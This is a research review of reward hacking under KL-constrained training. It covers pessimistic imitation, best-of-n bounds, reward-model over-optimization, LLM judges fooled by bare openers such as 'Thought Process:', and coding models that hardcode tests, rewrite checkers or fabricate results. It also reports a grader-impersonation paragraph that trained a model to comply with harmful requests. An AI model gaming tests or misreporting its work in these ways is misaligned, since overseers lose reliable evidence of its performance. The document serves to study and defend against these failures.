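The proposed remedy is to change the reference policy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, introduced an imitator that keeps several models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose one model gives two possible replies probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%. The imitator uses 40% and 30%. These add up to only 70%, and the imitator asks a person what to do the remaining 30% of the time.

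The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true model of the people, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never drops the true model.

While the true model remains, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. It follows that

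KL(trained policy ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(trained policy ‖ people).

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people too. If the people would never take some action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

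*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) also shows that the imitator's need for help declines, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The total number of requests can still grow without limit. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. A policy tied to this imitator must also be free to refuse to act, because the imitator might exclude every option.

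The guarantee covers only what people would never do. If they sometimes flatter, pad their answers or copy from a source, a perfect pessimistic imitator may still give those exploits appreciable probability.

No one can run the imitator as defined, because it compares every computable model. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it with feasible computation. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse one where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

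Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised further difficulties in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post about the imitator. He worried about models that predict people correctly until a moment when an error would do great harm. In the worst case, the number of requests for help grows in proportion to the weight of such models relative to the true one. Christiano would not be surprised if the true model took 100 more bits to specify than a harmful one, which would make the ratio about 10³⁰. Cohen guessed that the harmful model would be longer, since it must compute the right answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. He also expected efficient learning methods to run one hypothesis most of the time, in which case running many would take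 much more computation. Vanessa Kosoy thought that efficient methods could probably consider several.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another answered that if we can extrapolate from past rewards, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour as well. The reply was that rewards extrapolate further, since we could happily reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no person would take. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, and expect their approach to allow decent superhuman performance but not the best possible.

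### Later work on deferring and abstaining

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to get a similar guarantee without a KL constraint. Their agent maximizes expected reward most of the time. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −L, for a large L. When something simple happens for the first time, the agent can't exclude the hypothesis that every reward from then on will be −L. This lowers its expected reward, and if that falls below a set threshold, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. The theorem about silence-like exploits relies on the same uncertainty in new situations, but there the policy exploits the uncertainty instead of stopping because of it.

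Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the optimizing part of the agent never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with every bit in the event's description, so a 100-bit event needs an L above 10³⁰, unless the unknown constant in the bound is very favourable. Their limit on the expected number of safety handovers also grows in proportion to L. They have not tested the agent, which is not computable. It avoids beneficial as well as harmful novelty.

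*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related but more practical method that works with existing models. The algorithm repeatedly draws a candidate output from one of k models and computes its probability under each of them. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k, and abstains if it has accepted nothing after a set number of rounds. With three models and s = 2, it never accepts an output that only one model can produce. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it sometimes returns one of the rejected candidates instead of abstaining.

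Consensus sampling needs only samples and probabilities, which ordinary language models can supply. But it helps only where the models differ. If every model assigns the same small probability to a silent teacher, the algorithm accepts every silent response it samples.

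## Exploits of reward models and LLM judges

Best-of-n sampling is a simple test of whether an exploit was already in the reference policy's effective support. It draws n outputs from the unchanged reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so it can only return text that the reference policy generated. An exploit found through reinforcement learning may lie outside that support, because each update changes the policy that generates the next samples.

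### Best-of-n as a test of support

Best-of-n can return an exploit only if at least one of the n samples is an exploit. If the exploit class has mass p under the reference, then

P(best-of-n returns an exploit) ≤ P(at least one of the n samples is an exploit)

= 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

Best-of-n makes a class of outputs at most n times as common as it was. The rate at which best-of-n returns an exploit also sets a lower limit on p, the probability that a single sample falls in the class. If best-of-1,000 returns an exploit half the time, p is at least 0.07%, and if it does so 95% of the time, p is at least 0.3%. An exploit that best-of-1,000 finds often must therefore have a probability of roughly one in 1,000 or more. These limits also hold when p and the best-of-n rate are averaged over prompts.

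Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns an output y when no two outputs have the same reward. This probability is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that a reference sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. F(y) and F⁻(y) differ by π0(y), the reference model's probability of y, and the slope of uⁿ between 0 and 1 is never above n, so best-of-n returns y with probability at most n · π0(y). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL. At infinite order, where only the largest ratio of probabilities counts, the bound is ln n, which again limits that ratio to n.

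If best-of-1,000 sampling returns an exploit, the model can already produce it, but if it doesn't, the result is inconclusive. The exploit may be rare, or some honest answers may score just as well. Reinforcement learning could still reach the exploit in small steps.

Beirami and colleagues also show that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers treat as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally probable outputs and one scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two samples are identical, so the formula is accurate for long, varied answers. It can greatly overstate the divergence for a fixed exploit. If the highest-scoring output is a stock reply with a probability of 2%, best-of-60,000 returns it essentially every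 time at a divergence of 3.9 nats, not the 10 nats the formula gives.

### Where true reward falls

The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the "gold" model) as a substitute for the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The reference policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, not base models.

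As optimization against the proxy increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the team fitted the curve

gold score = d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

and a and b depend on the proxy. They chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then confirmed its prediction for n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at the reference's own score at d = a/b, which is four times the KL of the peak. If the peak came at n = 32, for example, all the improvement would be gone by about n = 60,000.

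Under best-of-n, the fall can only come from answers the reference model already writes. If bad answers of some kind make up half the selections at n = 60,000, the reference model produces them with a probability of at least one in 87,000. Such answers are rare, but a training run could easily draw 87,000 samples. The fall is therefore good evidence that reward models overrate some answers within the effective support of a fine-tuned model. It doesn't show what those answers look like or whether they share a flaw.

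Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score yields less gold reward than expected but never lowers it. The fall in gold reward therefore requires a different kind of error, such as heavy-tailed error or error that gets worse among the highest-scoring answers.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. In their runs, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on the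 training settings.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, and measures quality using GPT-4's comparisons. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fits these results well.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their reference model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is fully post-trained. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts at temperature 1, without discarding improbable tokens. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. They trained the proxies, which had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

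They then compared best-of-n with the tilted optimum, which they approximated by weighting each sampled answer in proportion to exp(r/β). Both methods could only choose among the 8,192 sampled answers, so neither could leave the reference's effective support at that number of samples. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any strength of optimization. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, in almost the same way for both methods. The pattern also held when a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model.

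These results establish how high the gold score can go. The fits and statistical tests don't cover how far it falls afterwards, so Gao and colleagues still provide the clearer evidence of a decline.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues explains why more optimization stops helping. Suppose that the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The comparisons set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about any others. If a fraction f of those answers is relevant to the prompt, the gain is at most

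σ√(2 ln(1 + 2fM)).

KL divergence beyond roughly ln(fM) therefore brings no further improvement. With f = 1%, 600 comparisons support a divergence of about 2.6 nats, and 300,000 support about 8.7. The possible gain less than doubles with 500 times as much data.

In this theoretical model, extra KL brings no benefit but does no harm, because each answer's reward is independent of the others. Real reward models generalize from the answers they were trained on to new ones, which is how they come to overrate a whole class of answers, and the theory doesn't account for this error.

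Soft best-of-n can reduce the damage by picking among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Aminian and colleagues find that this helps most when the proxy is poor. Suppose an exploit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each sample and scores 1 more than everything else. Ordinary best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, while the soft version with β = 0.2 returns it about 12% of the time. But the soft version also selects an excellent honest answer less often.

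### Exploits from common to rare

Length is probably the most common exploit, because almost every reference policy varies the length of its answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) describes a well-known bias of reward models towards longer answers even when they are no more helpful. No sharp line separates outputs that exploit this bias from those that don't, but we can still calculate how far a policy must move from the reference to produce longer answers. Suppose the reference's answer lengths follow a normal distribution and the reward rises linearly with length. The tilted optimum then has a higher average length but the same spread, and raising the average by k standard deviations requires a KL divergence of k²/2 nats from the reference. If answers average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, an average of 500 tokens requires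 only 2 nats, and 10 nats allows an average of nearly 750.

This favors length as an exploit when the KL budget is small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. A small budget might therefore steer training towards the exploit that requires the least divergence from the reference model, rather than prevent exploits in general. Correcting the objective for length did not fix over-optimization in those experiments and may have made it worse. Neither this paper nor the work of Miao and colleagues reports how often the reference model pads its answers.

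Formatting should be similarly easy to exploit. If a chat model uses headings and lists in 30% of its answers and a judge prefers them, always using them requires 1.2 nats. The 30% is illustrative because there is no good measured rate. The true rate would depend heavily on fine-tuning, which teaches many chat models a house style that a base model lacks. Fine-tuning may likewise account for much of the probability of overly cautious answers, which Miao and colleagues also list as a form of reward hacking.

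Dandapanthula and colleagues found that their model agreed with the user 3.1% of the time when the user had endorsed a wrong answer. At that rate, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 32 samples agrees with the user. However, their model was presumably fully post-trained.

Researchers disagree about whether pretrained models already flatter users in this way. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that large Anthropic models tended to repeat a user's stated views about as strongly before reinforcement learning as after it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's models and found the tendency in some fine-tuned models but not in the base models.

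Both findings could be correct. A base model predicts how a document will continue, so its answer depends on what kind of conversation the prompt suggests. It may also depend on how many transcripts of agreeable assistants were in the pretraining data, and that data differs between companies and years. The rate in one base model is therefore weak evidence about the rate in another.

Repetition is less common in ordinary samples. Miao and colleagues list excessive redundancy as one result of over-optimizing a learned reward model, but they don't report how often the reference model's outputs were redundant. The closest measurement is from Holtzman and colleagues, who found loops in 0.22% of ordinary samples from the base model GPT-2 Large. If a learned metric scored loops above everything else, best-of-1,000 would return one 89% of the time. A reward model could easily make this mistake, because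 1,000 labelled pairs of such samples would contain only about four loops.

Strings found by adversarial search are among the exploits a base model is least likely to produce. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which short phrases added to poor answers raised their scores, and in which nonsensical strings did well on benchmarks graded by language models. There are no measured rates for such strings before training, and sampling would probably never produce most of them. If a string has 20 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of one in 10,000, a model that always writes it has a KL divergence of 184 nats from the reference. Best-of-n would need about 10⁸⁰ samples to find the string. Training would probably find it only if parts of the string already raised the score.

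But an adversarial search can also find ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues started from a few phrases that fooled judges and searched 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for similar ones. GPT-4o accepted one of the results, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct solution to half the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. An answer may well begin with that sentence, but few answers would consist of it alone.

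### Fluent and unnatural failures

An early accident shows the difference between exploits within the reference model's ordinary writing and exploits far outside it. During the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training favored the lowest-rated text while still keeping the policy close to GPT-2, the reference model. Because the instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the policy soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep and discovered this only when training had finished.

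The reversed reward was a coding mistake rather than a subtle flaw in the reward model, but it is a useful test of the penalty. The optimum for the reversed reward is proportional to π0(y) · exp(−r(y)/β), so it favours the lowest-reward outputs that are still likely under the reference model. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, some of which contain explicit text, so it could get the worst possible scores with natural language. The team did not publish how often GPT-2 produced such text before fine-tuning. If the policy stayed within 10 nats of GPT-2, the team's target divergence in one task, the rate must have been at least one in 22,000.

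The over-optimized summaries of Stiennon and colleagues ran words together in a frantic headline style, with misspellings, rows of question marks and crude pleas for help, yet the reward model scored them highly. If such summaries, as a class, were roughly as rare as the policy's divergence of 250 nats suggests, best-of-n would have needed around 10¹⁰⁸ samples to find one. A stronger penalty on divergence would have prevented these unnatural summaries, but the penalty did not prevent the explicit text, which was fluent.

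Miao and colleagues argue that hacked outputs are typically unusual. They train a reward model that compresses each answer into a small set of features that predict human preferences. They measure how far these features are from those of answers from the fine-tuned reference model, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between features. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked were consistently outliers, while ordinary answers from the trained policies remained close to the reference model's. They propose penalizing this distance instead of the KL divergence.

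This is evidence against the view that most hacks are ordinary reference outputs, but an answer can be far from the centre of a reward model's features without being improbable. Miao and colleagues flag answers beyond a cutoff distance that would flag 1% of the reference's own answers if the features were normally distributed. A policy could produce only such answers at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, and best-of-1,000 sampling would almost always have some to choose from. Hacked answers much farther out could still be extremely rare under the reference.

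### A policy that stopped after the opening words

The experiment behind *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began as an ordinary training run. The policy, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on questions from a set of 30,000, with a KL penalty weight of 0.01. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference answer.

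Partway through training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The trained policy no longer solved problems. On 5,000 new questions, 94.3% of its answers consisted only of "Thought Process:", and another 3% consisted only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these answers as correct. Zhao and colleagues also list "Solution" as an opener of this kind, but it was not among the final policy's common answers.

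An opener on its own is a good example of a probable beginning with an improbable end. Its probability is

π0(opener) × π0(stop | opener).

Suppose the reference model begins 5% of its answers with "Thought Process:" and stops right there in one of every 100,000 of those. The full output then has a probability of one in 2 million. A model that always produces it has a KL divergence of about 14.5 nats from the reference, with 3 from the opening words and 11.5 from stopping. These figures are invented because Zhao and colleagues report how common each opener was only after training. The surge in KL suggests that stopping there was rare, though part of it could come from the shorter answers if the logged figure was a mean per token.

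It isn't clear how training found the exploit. The run drew four answers to each question, or about 120,000 in total. At a rate of one in 2 million, 120,000 samples from the unchanged reference model would probably not have included a bare "Thought Process:". But many other openers could also fool the judge, and base models can be quite likely to stop early. The policy may have found one of these openers first, or learned to give shorter and shorter answers that the judge still accepted.

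Once the policy found the exploit, the KL penalty was too weak to stop it, so the KL divergence was more useful as a warning. Suppose honest attempts earned an average reward of 0.5 and bare openers earned 0.9. With a weight of 0.01 on the KL of the whole answer, always using an opener would score better than the unchanged reference model as long as the KL was below 40 nats. This covers exploits with a probability as low as about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference model. The estimate is rough because the team normalized the rewards during training, but the margin is large.

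### How easily judges accepted empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses that contained no solution, including a blank space, punctuation marks and openers in several languages. They used five sets of questions, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of these responses that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any response and question set |
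|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
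| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The general-purpose judges had explicit instructions to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. These models are one to two years old, and newer ones may be much harder to fool. The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a single blank space for 57.7% of problems in one mathematics set, but for none in one of the general sets. A blank space is close to an empty output, which is the most probable response of some base models to many prompts, so a policy might not have to move far from such a base model to exploit that judge.

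Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters had lower false-positive rates than those with 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but its decisions barely agreed with those of human graders. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer with the reference, without properly reading the response. Their best evidence is that removing the question from the prompt reduced the average false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. On one of the general sets, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

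Giving judges more computation, by asking them to reason first and taking a majority vote of five decisions, did not reliably help. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Training the judge on truncated answers

The training data for the fix also combines a probable beginning with an improbable end. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 labelled judgements and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence and labelled it incorrect. A typical example was just a statement that solving the problem required finding some quantity. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples to produce the Master-RM judges.

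Ordinary samples would seldom provide such examples, because a model rarely stops after its first sentence. Truncation produces them directly, in the form a policy would write if it learned to stop early. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new training data, so memorization alone does not explain the low rates. Here one type of correction seems to cover a whole class of exploits, whereas in the model of Dandapanthula and colleagues each label corrected a single output.

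However, much of the improvement came from the original data. Multi-sub RM started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Master-RM-7B and trained on the original 160,000 examples. Its average false-positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the general-purpose model. Adding the truncated answers reduced the average to 0.1% and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

This reduction matters because training pushes a policy toward the judge's worst case rather than its average. On one general set, Multi-sub RM still accepted a blank space as the answer to 11.5% of questions, and a policy that could earn little reward by answering such questions correctly might learn to output a blank space instead. The repair also did not make the judge reject good answers indiscriminately. On 500 answers graded by people, Master-RM-7B had an agreement score of 0.90, against 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, where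 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The tests used fixed phrases, but a policy can search for new ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future judges may need to resist phrases that usually come late in a solution, such as remarks about checking one's work. Truncating solutions to their first sentence gives no examples of these later phrases.

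## Exploits of tests in coding tasks

Developers usually score code by running it against tests. A program can pass without solving the problem if it changes the check, substitutes an easier problem, reproduces the answers to visible test cases, or reads the expected answers from somewhere outside the task description. Models already use some of these exploits before training has rewarded them, at rates that range from several percent to too low to measure, even though the exploits seem to need more planning than padding an answer or copying a sentence. Almost all the models measured had already gone through post-training, so they are examples of possible reference policies, not of base models.

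### Rates before reinforcement learning

In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published some of the most direct measurements. It generated about 1,200 programming problems that the model DeepSeek V3 could not solve. Each problem comes with a checker with one deliberate flaw, and the prompt includes a hint that gives enough information to exploit the flaw. An answer counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed checker but fails a secure one.

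EleutherAI tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model that OpenAI had already post-trained. They fine-tuned it on examples of exploits, saved checkpoints along the way, and sampled 64 answers per problem from the early checkpoints. The first checkpoint had only one training step, so it should behave almost exactly like the released model. Its exploit rate was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 3,400 attempts. At that rate, a policy that always used an exploit would be 8.1 nats from the reference.

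This estimate is very uncertain because EleutherAI saw only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The true rate could be anywhere from about one in 41,000 to one in 1,400. The estimate also differs from the raw rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. EleutherAI does not explain the difference, which may come from averaging over problems.

The same model, GPT-OSS-20b, cheated about a hundred times as often on programming problems whose tests contradict the task description, so that no correct solution can pass. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, took about 200 of these problems from Impossible-LiveCodeBench and prompted the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Before any further training, it passed the tests anyway on 3% of the problems. On a similar set built from real bug-fixing tasks, its rate after reinforcement learning was about 19%, judging by the number of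 hacks they report. They describe the increase as slight, so the model must have cheated fairly often on those tasks before that training.

The type of exploit probably explains much of the difference. Fitting a program to one odd test case is close to ordinary programming, while EleutherAI's problems require a model to notice and exploit a particular flaw in a checker. So a model has no single rate of cheating on tests, even before training.

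### Exploits that never appeared

Both exploits at EleutherAI's first checkpoint were simple and needed very little code. EleutherAI saw no exploits of four more complicated types until checkpoint 25. Three of these types require code that reads the expected answers from the running checker, and the fourth requires the program to supply its own lenient checker.

| Checkpoint | Measured rate, all types | Measured rate, four complicated types | Importance-sampling estimate, all types |
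|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 44 | 0.066 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| 76 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 228 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 1.1 |

The zeros come from 62 problems with 64 attempts each, or 3,968 attempts per checkpoint. When none of N samples succeeds, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Here that limit is 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.076%. The overall rate at the first checkpoint was lower than this limit, so the zero there does not establish that the complicated exploits were rarer than the simple ones. By checkpoint 15 the overall rate had risen to 0.45%, at least six times the rate of the complicated exploits.

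As with the zero in 8,192 samples discussed earlier, a limit this high can't show that an exploit would stay rare during training. Khursheed and colleagues give an example from outside coding, in which a behaviour absent from the initial samples became almost universal. They began each of 313 harmful requests with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. GPT-OSS-20b complied with none of them, which only shows that its average compliance rate was below about 1%. They then rewarded it for complying with similar requests whenever the paragraph was present. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of the 313 requests. Training had sampled roughly 38,000 answers to harmful requests with the paragraph, so even a compliance rate of one in 5,000 would have produced several examples to reinforce. The judge also gave partial credit for partly helpful answers,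 so training could reinforce those before the model produced a fully compliant one.

A measured exploit rate of zero can also depend on how easy the tasks are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks in which they could run commands and edit files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, which puts their rates below about 1.3%. On harder versions, which offered the same exploits but took more work to solve honestly, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions.

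### Why importance sampling missed most exploits

Measuring a rate of one in a million by counting takes millions of samples. EleutherAI therefore tried importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where exploits are common and then corrects for having done so. If p is the model's own distribution and q is the other one,

P(exploit) = average of [p(y)/q(y) if y leads to an exploit, and 0 otherwise], over samples y from q.

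If q produces an opening a thousand times as often as the model would, each exploit that follows that opening counts as a thousandth of an exploit.

To obtain q, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning before its answers. The original model was given the first few words of that reasoning as an opening to continue. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time, about 140 times the normal rate. But the original model would rarely have written those openings itself, since their average log-probability was −15.8, or about one in seven million.

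The resulting estimate was too low by a factor of about 100,000 at the first checkpoint and about 90,000 at checkpoint 15. It came close to the measured rates only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and even then it sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

The method is correct on average, but the estimate from a typical run can be far off. Suppose a model exploits a checker once in 5,000 attempts after ordinary reasoning, and once in a million attempts after reasoning that plans the exploit. If nearly all samples from q contain planning, the estimate will usually be about one in a million, which is 200 times too low. The average is correct only because q very occasionally produces ordinary reasoning that ends in an exploit, and that sample gets an enormous weight.

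EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. The early exploits looked accidental, as if the model had been solving the problem normally and happened to write code that triggered a flaw in the tests.

However, a word search can't establish that an exploit was an accident. Thaman found that 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, which typically presented the exploit as efficient or pragmatic. One model read the script that would check its submission, saw that it verified only the format, and made up plausible results, citing time constraints. It might never have used a word like "cheat". Some of EleutherAI's early exploits could be of this kind.

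Reinforcement learning rewards an accidental exploit as much as a deliberate one, so the relevant class mass is the total probability of every route to the exploit. If most early exploits come from ordinary reasoning, a search for plans to cheat will underestimate how easily training can find them.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later exceeded a 10% rate from those that did not. But most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, which made this much easier than predicting what a single reinforcement-learning run will do.

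### Whether training finds rare exploits

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained models on a task where both honest success and cheating are easy to verify. The model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each of a few given numbers once and equals a target. It receives the problem and the checking function as two files and returns edited versions of both. Training rewards any answer that passes the returned check. The team separately tests each expression against the original problem, and counts an answer as a hack if it passes the returned check but fails this test.

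The team trained eight models on this task without fine-tuning them first. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up hacking in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the problem. In one published example, it tried three expressions, found that none reached the target, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and replaced the target with the value of its last expression. This is close to an honest mistake that a model could easily make before any training, while completely replacing the checking function looks like a larger departure.

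The six models that did not learn to hack provide limited evidence about how likely the exploit was before training. Each run sampled about 160,000 answers, so an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 would have appeared about 16 times. The exploit may have been rarer than that in these models, or it may have appeared and training may have favored honest answers instead.

The second possibility is realistic because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, scores answers. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is a hack that earns 1 and the others all earn 0, the hack's score is about 2.6. If four honest answers also earn 1, its score falls to about 0.8. If all eight answers earn 1, the score is zero. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that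 the model cannot solve honestly.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 GRPO training runs on programming problems that contain one of two loopholes. In one, the model can supply its own test function. In the other, it can see a few example tests and hardcode their answers. The models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, names that normally refer to the post-trained versions. For each run, the team recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

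Policies that hacked more often before training did not reliably reach this step sooner. Some that seldom hacked at first found the exploit and amplified it quickly, while others that hacked more often took much longer. Even with the same starting model, the timing changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems, and the number of answers per problem. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work that found the initial rate informative, so it is probably one factor among several.

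Sampling more answers per problem could make hacking start earlier in training, as we would expect if the model has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. At a rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, a group of 16 answers has a 0.5% chance of containing at least one exploit, and a group of 64 has a 1.8% chance. An average run in their dataset drew about 59,000 answers, which would include around 17 exploits at that rate even if the policy never changed. Exploits as rare as those EleutherAI measured would therefore still turn up in an ordinary training run.

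Training on easy problems first also made hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest answers compete with the hacks found during training. This explanation fits how GRPO assigns credit and Thaman's finding that models cheat more when the honest solution takes more work.

A shortcut that is rare at the start can become the most common one. In the environment with visible example tests, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and obvious hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate. One likely reason is that hardcoding works on almost any problem, while an ordinary wrong program passes only by luck.

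### Fine-tuning data as a source of exploits

Developers often fine-tune a model on examples from a stronger one before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues did this with about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. Following common practice, they kept only the answers that earned the proxy reward. This removed honest failures but kept the hacks, which made up fewer than 200 of the 15,599 remaining examples (about 1.2%).

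After fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero, but reinforcement learning then affected them very differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack when trained directly, hacked in 96.3% of its answers in the final evaluation with greedy decoding, and in 85.0% when sampled at a temperature of 1. Qwen3-8B also came to hack most of the time, though more slowly. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

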